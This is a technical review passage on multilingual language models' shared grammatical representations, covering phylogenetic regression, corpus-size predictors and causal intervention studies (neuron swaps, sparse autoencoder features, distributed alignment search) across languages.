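Grouping languages by genus or family treats all members of a group as equally related. A family-level effect, for example, would treat Spanish and Portuguese as no closer than Spanish and Greek. Phylogenetic methods replace the groups with a family tree whose branches have lengths. In the model that Jäger (2026), in *Computational Typology*, uses, the covariance between two languages falls with the distance between them on the tree:

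$$\text{Cov}(x_i, x_j) = \frac{\sigma^2}{2\lambda}\, e^{-\lambda t_{ij}}$$

Here $t_{ij}$ is the length of the path from one language to the other, $\sigma$ controls how much the property varies at random, and $\lambda$ controls how strongly it returns to a long-term average.

Jäger's two case studies show why this is useful. In the first, the number of speakers and the number of speech sounds correlate at 0.39 across 1,182 languages if the languages are treated as independent. In the phylogenetic model, changes in the two along the tree are uncorrelated (−0.04, 95% interval −0.10 to 0.02). A correlation of 0.58 remains between families, which Jäger attributes to a third factor connected to geography. In the second, languages that rely more on prefixes also tend to have prepositions, and this association holds both along the tree and between families.

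The correlation between data volume and neuron overlap might hold within the Slavic languages and within the Germanic ones, as it should if data volume has a real effect. Or it might come entirely from differences between European languages and the rest.

*Phylogenetic typology* (Jäger and Wahle, 2021) describes an older remedy in linguistics, which is to sample only one language from each group. For neuron overlap, this would remove the effect researchers want to measure, because taking one language from each of the 16 genera in the 43-language study would leave 120 pairs, none within a genus.

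Neuron overlap needs a further step, because it belongs to a pair of languages and the tree describes single ones. Biologists have the same difficulty with properties such as how well two species interbreed. Anderson (2025), in *Comparative Analyses of Lineage-Pair Traits*, provides software that works out the expected covariance between pairs from a tree. By default, it assumes that the outcome depends on the squared difference between the two members in some underlying property $X$. If $X$ is normally distributed with the same mean in every language, and $\Sigma_{ik}$ is the covariance between languages $i$ and $k$, then:

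$$\text{Cov}\big((X_i - X_j)^2, (X_k - X_l)^2\big) = 2\,(\Sigma_{ik} - \Sigma_{il} - \Sigma_{jk} + \Sigma_{jl})^2$$

Suppose that $X$ has a variance of 1, a correlation of 0.8 within a genus and no correlation between genera. The pairs Russian–Spanish and Polish–Portuguese have no language in common, but their squared differences in $X$ have a correlation of 0.64. For Russian–Spanish and Russian–Basque, which share Russian, the correlation is only 0.25. A model with independent language effects would account for the correlation of 0.25 but not the correlation of 0.64.

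The regression then has two sources of noise, one that follows the pair covariance matrix $C$ and one that is independent:

$$y = X\beta + u + \varepsilon, \qquad u \sim N(0, \sigma_p^2 C), \quad \varepsilon \sim N(0, \sigma_r^2 I)$$

In this equation, $X$ is the table of predictors. The software also offers beta regression, which suits outcomes between 0 and 1, such as overlap. An overlap of exactly zero would need a small adjustment, because the beta distribution normally excludes zero.

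*The comparative analysis of lineage-pair traits* (Anderson et al., 2025) reports that these models outperformed earlier methods in simulations. In its reanalysis of data on hybrid birds, the relationship between the age of a pair of species and their reproductive isolation became stronger, so accounting for dependence does not always weaken a result.

Phylogenetic regression depends on a reasonable tree. Jäger's tree covers 3,399 languages but places Greek next to Germanic and Armenian outside the rest of Indo-European, both doubtful. In a mostly Indo-European sample, such errors could affect the estimates. One precaution is to repeat the analysis with many plausible trees. *Evolution and trade-off dynamics of functional load* (Round, Dockum and Ryder, 2021) did this with 1,000 trees for 90 Australian languages. These trees also come from vocabulary, so controlling for them may remove some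 of the effect of shared words along with that of descent.

### Data volume for a pair of languages

Genus and typological distance describe pairs of languages, but each language has its own data volume, so researchers have to combine two volumes into one number. Each way of combining them corresponds to a different hypothesis. The examples below use CC-100 sizes in GiB, with base-10 logarithms for the difference.

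| Pair | Minimum | Product | Difference of logarithms |
|---|---|---|---|
| English–Russian | 278.0 | 83,622 | 0.03 |
| English–Breton | 0.1 | 30 | 3.48 |
| Icelandic–Belarusian | 3.2 | 14 | 0.13 |
| Welsh–Breton | 0.1 | 0.08 | 0.90 |

The minimum of the two corpus sizes fits the hypothesis that the language with less text limits sharing, perhaps because the model has not learned its grammar well enough. Under this hypothesis, adding English text would not increase sharing between English and Breton. The product fits the hypothesis that more text in either language increases sharing, so a large English corpus can make up for a small Breton one. English–Breton therefore ranks above Icelandic–Belarusian by product but below it by minimum.

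The difference between the logarithms of two languages' corpus sizes measures their imbalance but doesn't reflect their combined size. Icelandic–Belarusian is almost as balanced as English–Russian, although its corpora are far smaller. Imbalance could reduce sharing, but it could also increase it if a model reuses what it has learned from a dominant language, as the experiments by Harrasse and colleagues suggest.

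Researchers do not have to choose between these hypotheses in advance. For corpus sizes $a$ and $b$, let $S = \log a + \log b$, which is the logarithm of the product, and let $D = |\log a - \log b|$. The logarithm of the minimum is then:

$$\log \min(a,b) = \tfrac{1}{2}(S - D)$$

A regression cannot include all three, because any two determine the third. It can include $S$ and $D$, and each hypothesis predicts different values for their coefficients, $\beta_S$ and $\beta_D$. If the smaller corpus limits sharing, $\beta_S$ should be positive and $\beta_D$ should be negative and equally large. If only the product matters, $\beta_D$ should be zero, and if only balance matters, $\beta_S$ should be zero.

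Logarithms also make it easier to account for XLM-R's oversampling of small languages. On a logarithmic scale, the oversampling multiplies the differences in training data between languages by 0.3, which changes the size of the regression's coefficients but not how well the regression fits.

### A joint regression and its sample

These pieces combine into one regression for a given grammatical category and model:

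$$y_{ij} = \beta_0 + \beta_G G_{ij} + \beta_T T_{ij} + \beta_S S_{ij} + \beta_D D_{ij} + u_i + u_j + v_{g(i)g(j)} + \varepsilon_{ij}$$

The outcome $y_{ij}$ is overlap, adjusted for chance and for the reliability of the neuron lists. $G_{ij}$ is 1 for languages in the same genus and 0 otherwise, $T_{ij}$ is typological similarity, and $g(i)$ is the genus of language $i$. A phylogenetic version would replace the genus-combination effects $v$ with noise that follows the pair covariance matrix. Shared script and shared word pieces would be useful additional controls. The product of $T_{ij}$ and $D_{ij}$ would also be useful, since Issam and colleagues' results suggest that typology matters more when training is unbalanced.

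The coefficient $\beta_G$ is the extra overlap between languages of the same genus, compared with languages of different genera that have the same typological similarity and training data. Descent is one of the main reasons languages have similar grammars, so holding typology constant removes part of its effect. A small $\beta_G$ could therefore mean that descent is unimportant, or that it works mainly through inherited grammar. A regression without typology would estimate the whole association with genus, including the part that works through inherited grammar.

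Measurement error can also cause one predictor's effect to be attributed to another. Genus does not distinguish Norwegian–Danish from Norwegian–Icelandic, but typological similarity does. If overlap depends on how closely two languages are related, $\beta_T$ will absorb some of that effect. Replacing $G_{ij}$ with distance on a family tree would reduce this problem.

The number of genera limits the sample more than the number of pairs does. In the 43-language study, only seven genera have more than one language, and three of those have just two. If the advantage of sharing a genus varies between genera with a standard deviation of 6 percentage points, the standard error of the average advantage would be 2.3 points with seven genera and 1.3 with twenty, even with perfect measurements within each genus. Three languages from each of 20 genera would make 60 languages and 1,770 pairs. Only 60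 of those pairs would be within a genus, fewer than the present 94, but they would be spread evenly across genera, whereas nearly half of the present ones are Slavic.

Ideally, the languages within each genus should differ in grammar, as Icelandic and Norwegian do, and in corpus size, as Russian and Belarusian do. The sample should also contain unrelated languages with similar grammars. Researchers can choose languages by their typological features because the outcome they are measuring is neuron overlap. Ploeger and colleagues note that this would be circular in a study of how those features are distributed. Choosing languages by their neuron overlap would bias the result.

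Existing models may not support such a sample, particularly for genera like Celtic, in which every language has little text. Researchers could still isolate the effect of data volume by training several models on the same languages and randomly varying how much text each language receives. A pair's genus and typology would stay the same across models, so a consistent change in its overlap would have to come from the data. Separating genus from typology would still depend on finding the right languages.

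## Causal interventions that compare the predictors

A large overlap in neurons does not show that the model uses the shared neurons in both languages. If Russian and English shared 20 of their top 50 neurons for number, the model might still use those 20 to choose English verb endings but rely on different neurons in Russian. Kryvosheieva and colleagues disabled agreement neurons only in tests of English, and describe their analyses as mainly correlational.

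A stronger test is to identify a grammatical representation in the model using one language, change it while the model processes another, and measure the effect on the output. Boguraev, Nakai and colleagues (2026) did this across 15 languages in *Causal Interventions Reveal Typologically Organized Syntactic Mechanisms in Multilingual Language Models*, then examined how well relatedness, typological distance and training data predict the effect. Two earlier studies did part of this analysis.

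### Swapping single neurons

Mueller, Xia and Linzen (2022), in *Causal Analysis of Syntactic Agreement Neurons in Multilingual Language Models*, studied subject–verb agreement in m-BERT and XGLM, a generative multilingual model. They used English sentences such as "The doctor near the cars observes it" and translations into French, German, Dutch and Finnish. For each sentence, they divided the probability of the wrong verb form (*observe*) by that of the right one (*observes*). They changed *doctor* to *doctors*, saved one neuron's activation, and inserted it into the model's run on the original sentence. The neuron's effect is the relative change in the ratio, so a rise from 0.10 to 0.15 is an effect of 0.5. They repeated this for every neuron and listed the 30 with the largest effects in each language.

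In XGLM, the lists of agreement neurons for different languages overlapped significantly for every sentence structure. In m-BERT, most overlaps were not significant, although Stańczak and colleagues had found significant overlap for number in 40% of language pairs in the same model. One explanation is that the information a model encodes can differ from the information it uses, a distinction made by Antverg and Belinkov. In both models, most agreement neurons were specific to one language.

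The difference between the two models may be partly due to their size. Across all layers, m-BERT has 9,984 neurons and this version of XGLM has 25,600. Two random lists of 30 neurons would share at least one 8.6% of the time in m-BERT but only 3.5% of the time in XGLM. At a significance threshold of 0.05, a single shared neuron would therefore be significant in XGLM but not in m-BERT.

Like Gidi and colleagues' later comparison of attention heads, this study intervened within each language and then compared the results, so it did not test whether the English neurons affect French verbs. The sample was also too small to compare predictors, because the method required nouns and verbs that the tokenizer keeps as single tokens, which limited the study to languages with a lot of training text.

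### Grammatical features in larger models

Brinkmann, Wendler and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Models Share Representations of Latent Grammatical Concepts*, used the features of a sparse autoencoder instead of neurons. A sparse autoencoder is a second network that learns to rewrite a model's vector as a sum of a few directions from a large set. Each direction is a feature and ideally represents one recognisable thing, such as a plural noun.

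The researchers studied 23 languages in the 8-billion-parameter versions of Llama 3 and Aya 23. More than 90% of Llama 3's training text is English, while Aya 23's developers designed it for those 23 languages. For each grammatical category and language, the researchers trained a probe on the model's middle layer and estimated how much each feature contributed to the probe's score. They then listed the 32 most influential features for each language and, for each pair of languages, divided the number of features in both lists by the number in either.

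The overlap reached 50% for some categories, or about 21 features in common between two lists of 32. One feature was among the most influential in all 15 languages that mark gender. Features for different grammatical values, such as masculine and plural, overlapped by an average of only 13.9%, so most of the sharing seems specific to a category. Overlap was similar in Llama 3 and Aya 23, which suggests that a model does not need balanced training data to share grammar between languages.

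Brinkmann and colleagues then removed every feature that was influential in at least two languages and tested the probes again. The probes' average performance in Llama 3 fell to 61%. Removing only the most multilingual quarter of these features lowered it to 64%. But they ranked features partly by the strength of their effect, so this quarter was likely to be important whether or not the features were multilingual.

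These results describe what the probes rely on, which may differ from what the model relies on. To test the model itself, Brinkmann and colleagues set a single feature to an unusually high or low value while Llama 3 translated between English, French, German and Turkish. This often changed the tense, number or gender of the translation, usually without affecting the other categories. For some categories, changing one feature was not enough to change the translation, and some features that strongly affected the probe had little effect on the model's output. The researchers also had to tune the values for each language and category, and extreme values sometimes produced nonsense. The experiment is good evidence that languages can share a feature that affects output, but four languages are too few to explain why some languages share more features than others.

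### Finding a direction in one language and swapping it in another

Boguraev and colleagues used distributed alignment search, a method from *Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations* (2023). It looks for a direction in the model's vectors that controls a chosen property. To find one for number in Italian and test it in Bulgarian, the procedure is:

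1. Choose a layer and a position in the sentence, such as the preposition in *L'uomo vicino alla tavola è* ("The man near the table is").
2. Run the model on this singular sentence and on its plural counterpart, *Gli uomini vicino alla tavola sono*. Save the two vectors at the chosen place, $b$ for the singular and $s$ for the plural.
3. Run the singular sentence again, but replace the part of $b$ that lies along a direction $a$ with the corresponding part of $s$.
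4. Adjust $a$ so that the model becomes more likely to predict the plural verb, and repeat with other sentence pairs. Boguraev and colleagues used 100 training steps with four pairs in each.
5. Fix $a$. Take a singular and a plural sentence in Bulgarian, swap the part along the Italian direction between them, and measure the change in the predicted verb.

If $a$ has length 1, the new vector in step 3 is:

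$$b' = b + (s \cdot a - b \cdot a)\, a$$

For a vector of two neurons, suppose $a = (0.6, 0.8)$, the singular sentence gives $b = (1, 3)$ and the plural one gives $s = (5, 5)$. Their values along $a$ are 3 and 7, so the swap adds $4a$ to $b$, which gives $b' = (3.4, 6.2)$. Both neurons change, but anything the vector encodes at right angles to $a$ stays the same. The swap avoids a weakness of counting neurons, because the direction can be spread over hundreds of them.

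Both vectors in the swap come from Bulgarian sentences, and only the direction comes from Italian. The swap has no effect if Bulgarian singular and plural sentences have the same value along that direction, or if the model does not use the difference. Reversing the direction does not change the formula, so, as with neuron overlap, two languages could count as sharing the direction even if plurals had high values in one and low values in the other.

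The researchers took their outcome measure and training settings from *CausalGym* (2024), a benchmark of causal methods on linguistic tasks. The measure, which they call odds, is on a logarithmic scale. If $p$ is the probability before the swap and $p'$ the probability after it, then:

$$\text{odds} = \log\frac{p'(\text{plural verb})}{p'(\text{singular verb})} - \log\frac{p(\text{plural verb})}{p(\text{singular verb})}$$

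If the singular and plural verbs have probabilities of 0.8 and 0.1 before the swap, and 0.2 and 0.6 after it, the odds are about 3.2. The researchers summarised each position by its highest odds in any layer, the "max odds".

### Three constructions and their controls

The study covered three constructions, with three positions tested in each:

| Construction | English template | Languages |
|---|---|---|
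| Number agreement | The man/men near the cabinet *is/are* | 12 |
| Gender agreement of pronouns | James/Mary lied because *he/she* | 13 |
| Filler–gap | I know that/what she saw *the/.* | 7 |

In a filler–gap construction, an earlier word takes the place of a missing one. The sentence "I know what she saw" can end there because *what* is the object of *saw*, whereas "I know that she saw" still needs an object.

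The pronoun construction requires the model to know whether a name is usually a man's or a woman's. It does not test grammatical gender in the sense used for Russian nouns, since it includes Chinese, Japanese and Korean, which have no noun genders.

The four models were mGPT and Tiny Aya, both designed to be multilingual, and the versions of Llama 3.2 with 1 and 3 billion parameters. All four handled the sentences well, with at least 90% accuracy in 115 of the 128 combinations of model, language and construction.

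One control kept the sentences but replaced the verbs with arbitrary words, such as *dog* and *run*. If a swap made *run* more likely than *dog*, the direction would not be specific to agreement. Another control applied the direction for one construction to a different construction. Transfer between languages was significantly higher than in both controls for every construction, model and position.

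These controls do not rule out the possibility that the direction captures the shared meaning of *men* and *uomini* rather than grammatical number, since the sentences are close translations of each other. The researchers tested this by replacing *is/are* with *has/have* and making similar changes in the other languages. For number agreement, transfer remained significantly above the controls everywhere. For filler–gap sentences, transfer was significantly above the arbitrary-word control in only 4 of 12 comparisons, which the researchers attribute to the small number of languages and to how they scaled the scores.

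Changing the verb shows that the direction is not tied to the words *is* and *are*. But the subjects stayed the same, so the direction could still represent the idea of several people, which a model might share between languages even if it handled their grammar separately. Testing subjects that are grammatically plural but refer to one thing, such as English *scissors*, would help to distinguish grammatical number from the number of things the subject refers to.

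### Interpreting the size of an effect

The odds may also exaggerate how much the model uses a direction. *Whose Effect Is It?* (Tanyel and Ayvaz, 2026) compared distributed alignment search with simply replacing the whole vector $b$ with $s$. Replacing the whole vector involves no training, so its effect comes entirely from the model. In six small models, a swap along a single direction had a significantly larger effect than replacing the whole vector at 16,489 of the 18,221 places tested, even though the swap changes only part of the vector.

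This is possible because parts of the vector can work against each other. The effects of parts at right angles add up roughly to the effect of the whole. If copying the whole vector raises the log odds by 2 and swapping along the learned direction raises them by 6, the rest of the vector must lower them by about 4. Boguraev and colleagues used training that always rewards a larger effect, which tends to find such directions. *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (2023) had already warned that swapping part of a vector can mislead researchers about how a model works.

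The comparisons with the controls are still informative because the same kind of training produced every direction. Comparisons between language pairs are less reliable, because if the exaggeration is greater for some pairs than for others, part of the difference in odds comes from the method. Copying whole vectors in each language would give a reference point, but Boguraev and colleagues do not report this.

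### Transfer within a genus

Boguraev and colleagues use "family" for groups such as Germanic, Romance and Slavic, which are called genera here. They divided each cross-language score by the score within the language that supplied the direction, then compared transfer to languages in the same genus with transfer to all other languages. Transfer within a genus was significantly higher in 7 of 12 comparisons for number agreement, 6 of 12 for gender agreement and none of 12 for filler–gap sentences. The advantage was most consistent at the preposition in number agreement, where it was significant in all four models.

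The comparison probably understates the effect of genus, because the group of all other languages includes those in the same genus. For number agreement, 38 of the 132 possible transfers between different languages are within a genus. If every transfer counts equally, the measured difference is about 29% smaller than it would be if the comparison group included only languages from other genera. Thirty of the 38 transfers are between Romance languages, so the result also provides little evidence about Germanic or Slavic languages.

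Some of the within-genus advantage may come from inherited words. Spanish and Galician both use *son* for "are", and English and Dutch both use *is*. When the researchers tested number agreement with the replacement verbs, the advantage was significant in only 2 of 12 comparisons. This is what one would expect if shared verb forms contributed, although counting significant results is a crude way to compare two analyses.

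The researchers also examined whether related languages have similar patterns of transfer. They placed the languages in a low-dimensional space according to their scores and calculated silhouette scores for the genera. A silhouette score is close to 1 if languages are much nearer to their own group than to any other, and negative if they are nearer to another group. The average over models and positions was 0.00 for number agreement, −0.08 for gender agreement and 0.23 for filler–gap sentences, so related languages formed loose groups at best.

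### Typological distance

To test typological distance, Boguraev and colleagues fitted a mixed-effects model at each position. It predicts max odds from the lang2vec distance between the two languages, the size of the model and the interaction between distance and size. It also gives each source language, target language and model its own baseline. Greater typological distance predicted less transfer at all nine positions, with p-values below 0.001. The coefficients were:

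| Construction | First position | Second position | Third position |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number agreement | −0.58 (subject) | −0.56 (preposition) | −0.43 (second noun) |
| Gender agreement | −0.46 (name) | −0.32 (verb) | −0.50 (*because*) |
| Filler–gap | −0.54 (*that/what*) | −0.78 (subject) | −1.04 (verb) |

Distance is measured in standard deviations. For example, at the subject position in number agreement, an increase of one standard deviation in distance was associated with max odds that were 0.58 lower. Swaps within each language also had much larger effects in filler–gap sentences, so the larger coefficients for these sentences do not necessarily mean that typology matters more for them.

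This is more consistent than any earlier evidence for typology, since it holds in three constructions and on a measure of what controls the model's output. However, the study examines the predictors on the same languages but never in the same regression. The regression on distance leaves out genus, training data, script and vocabulary, so the distance coefficient can include their effects. For example, many of the closest pairs are Romance, so some of the apparent effect of distance could come from shared genus.

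Two technical choices could make the result look stronger than it is. The researchers do not say that they excluded scores for a direction tested in its own language. These scores have a typological distance of zero and generally the highest odds, so including them would make the slope steeper. The researchers also tried to let the effect of distance vary between languages, but had to simplify the regression so that only the baselines vary, which makes the p-values too low if the effect does vary.

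In *The Score Is Not the Structure*, Rahbar (2026) found much weaker evidence for an effect of distance. Rahbar studied subject–verb agreement in 17 languages in XGLM, including Hindi, Turkish, Basque and Arabic. For each language, a probe learned to distinguish grammatical from ungrammatical sentences using the verb's vector. Rahbar then added the probe's direction to the model's vectors while it read another language, and measured how much this strengthened the model's preference for grammatical sentences.

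The intervention worked across languages, raising the log-probability advantage of the grammatical sentence by an average of 2.85 more than a random direction did. The average was positive for every source language. The effect declined slightly with typological distance (a correlation of −0.22). The p-value for this correlation was 0.0006 when the 272 ordered language pairs were treated as independent, but 0.155 when the language labels were shuffled, as in a Mantel test.

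The probes alone showed a clearer relationship. They transferred less well to more distant languages, with a correlation of −0.66 that remained significant in a test that shuffled the languages. But the probes for Hindi, Urdu, Turkish and Arabic were no better than guessing even in their own language, and these are four of the five most distant languages in the sample. Without these four languages, the correlation weakened to −0.47. Rahbar could not tell how much of the weakening came from removing the failed probes and how much from the narrower range of distances.

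The two studies do not strictly contradict each other. With 17 languages, Rahbar could easily have missed a moderate effect. Rahbar also used a single layer of one model and a direction for grammaticality. Boguraev and colleagues used the best layer of each of four models and a separate direction for each construction, and their sentences were nearly identical across languages, which removes a source of noise. But their baselines for individual languages do not account for similarities among whole genera. Repeating their regression with genus included, or with only pairs from different genera, would show whether typology has an effect of its own.

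### Vocabulary, cognates and the limits of the sample

Boguraev and colleagues recognised that lang2vec distance could be a proxy for other kinds of similarity, so they compared it with four other measures: shared features in Grambank, the proportion of cognates, shared word pieces in a collection of translated sentences, and shared word pieces in their own templates. All the pairwise correlations were significantly positive, and most were strong. Correlations involving the templates were weaker, perhaps because some template positions contain only one or two different words. Blaschke and colleagues had already encountered the same problem of correlated measures in a much larger sample.

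The researchers could not separate these five strongly correlated measures because they had too few languages. They had no Grambank data for German, Bulgarian, Spanish or Romanian, and no cognate data for Galician, Chinese, Japanese or Korean. Only seven of the 15 languages have all five measures, which leaves 21 language pairs for number agreement. For filler–gap sentences, only five languages and ten pairs remain.

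This also weakens their argument that transfer would not depend on typological distance if the directions only captured translations of the same words. A model may also align the vocabularies of similar languages more closely, particularly when they have many cognates. Transfer between languages with different scripts was above the controls, so shared spelling cannot explain all of it, but shared meaning could still explain some.

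### Training data and model size

The researchers examined training data as a predictor only in mGPT, the one model in the study with public training data. They estimated the amount of data in each language by counting its documents in mC4, a web collection that supplied much of mGPT's training text. For each language, they measured outward transfer (how well its directions work in other languages) and inward transfer (how well other languages' directions work in it). They did this by counting the connections with transfer scores above a threshold and repeating the count for many thresholds, which is roughly equivalent to adding up the scores.

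Boguraev and colleagues found that languages with more outward transfer also tended to have more inward transfer, with correlations of 0.70 for number agreement, 0.89 for gender agreement and 0.44 for filler–gap sentences. They had expected languages with more text to have more outward transfer, and languages with less text to have more inward transfer. They call the languages that score high on both "hubs" and found that these tend to be typologically central, meaning similar on average to the other languages in the sample.

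| Pearson correlation | Number agreement | Gender agreement | Filler–gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training data and outward transfer | 0.18 | 0.63 | 0.36 |
| Training data and inward transfer | 0.25 | 0.77 | −0.06 |
| Training data and average of both | 0.23 | 0.72 | 0.20 |
| Typological centrality and average of both | 0.59 | 0.85 | 0.75 |

The researchers conclude that training data has little effect. This conclusion fits the results for number agreement and filler–gap sentences better than those for gender agreement, where each of the three correlations with data would be significant on its own with 13 languages. Centrality has a higher correlation than data in every column, but the researchers do not report how strongly centrality and data are related. For gender agreement, either could account for part of the other's correlation.

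The correlations are also very imprecise. With 12 languages, the 95% interval around the correlation of 0.23 for number agreement runs from about −0.40 to 0.71. A true correlation of 0.5 would reach significance less than 40% of the time. The researchers call these results suggestive because each correlation includes only 7 to 13 languages.

Stańczak and colleagues, by contrast, reported a very high correlation between corpus size and neuron overlap. Several differences between the studies could explain the conflicting results. Stańczak and colleagues ranked the corpora by size, whereas Boguraev and colleagues used Pearson correlations and do not mention taking logarithms of the document counts. If they used raw counts, the very large English corpus could dominate the correlation. The document counts are also an imperfect measure of training data, because mGPT trained on Wikipedia as well.

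The range of languages is probably more important. Most of the 15 have plenty of text online, and the models handled simple, frequent words in nearly all of them. Stańczak and colleagues included Irish and Belarusian, which have far less text online. The new result is compatible with two explanations. More data might increase sharing only until the model has learned a language's basic grammar, in which case a sample of well-learned languages would show little effect. Alternatively, the earlier correlation may have come largely from unreliable neuron lists in languages with little text.

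The amount of mixed-language text may matter more than the total amount of training text. In *A Theory of Platonic Representations in Language Models*, Doshi, Zhou and colleagues (2026) trained small models on artificial languages with the same abstract rules but different surface rules. They distinguish similar geometry, where translated sentences have similar neighbours in each language, from shared directions, which an intervention needs in order to transfer between languages. In their account, geometry becomes more similar with closer languages and more training data, while shared directions develop when the training text contains enough sentences that mix the languages. This does not resolve the conflict by itself, because neuron overlap also depends on the languages using the same positions in the vector. But it suggests that the amount of mixed-language text is another predictor, which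 neither study of real languages measured.

Model size had no significant main effect at any position, although the researchers had expected smaller models to share more. With only four models, which also differ in their training data, the test could detect only a very large effect. However, typological distance predicted transfer more strongly in larger models at two positions in number agreement and one in gender agreement. At the verb in gender agreement, for example, the coefficient for distance was −0.32 in a model of average size and −0.48 in one a standard deviation larger.

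Adding languages with much smaller corpora would be a better test of data volume, and mGPT supports 61 languages to choose from. But the method trains only on sentences that the model already gets right, and there would be few such sentences in a language that the model has barely learned. This makes it hardest to include the languages most likely to reveal an effect of data volume.
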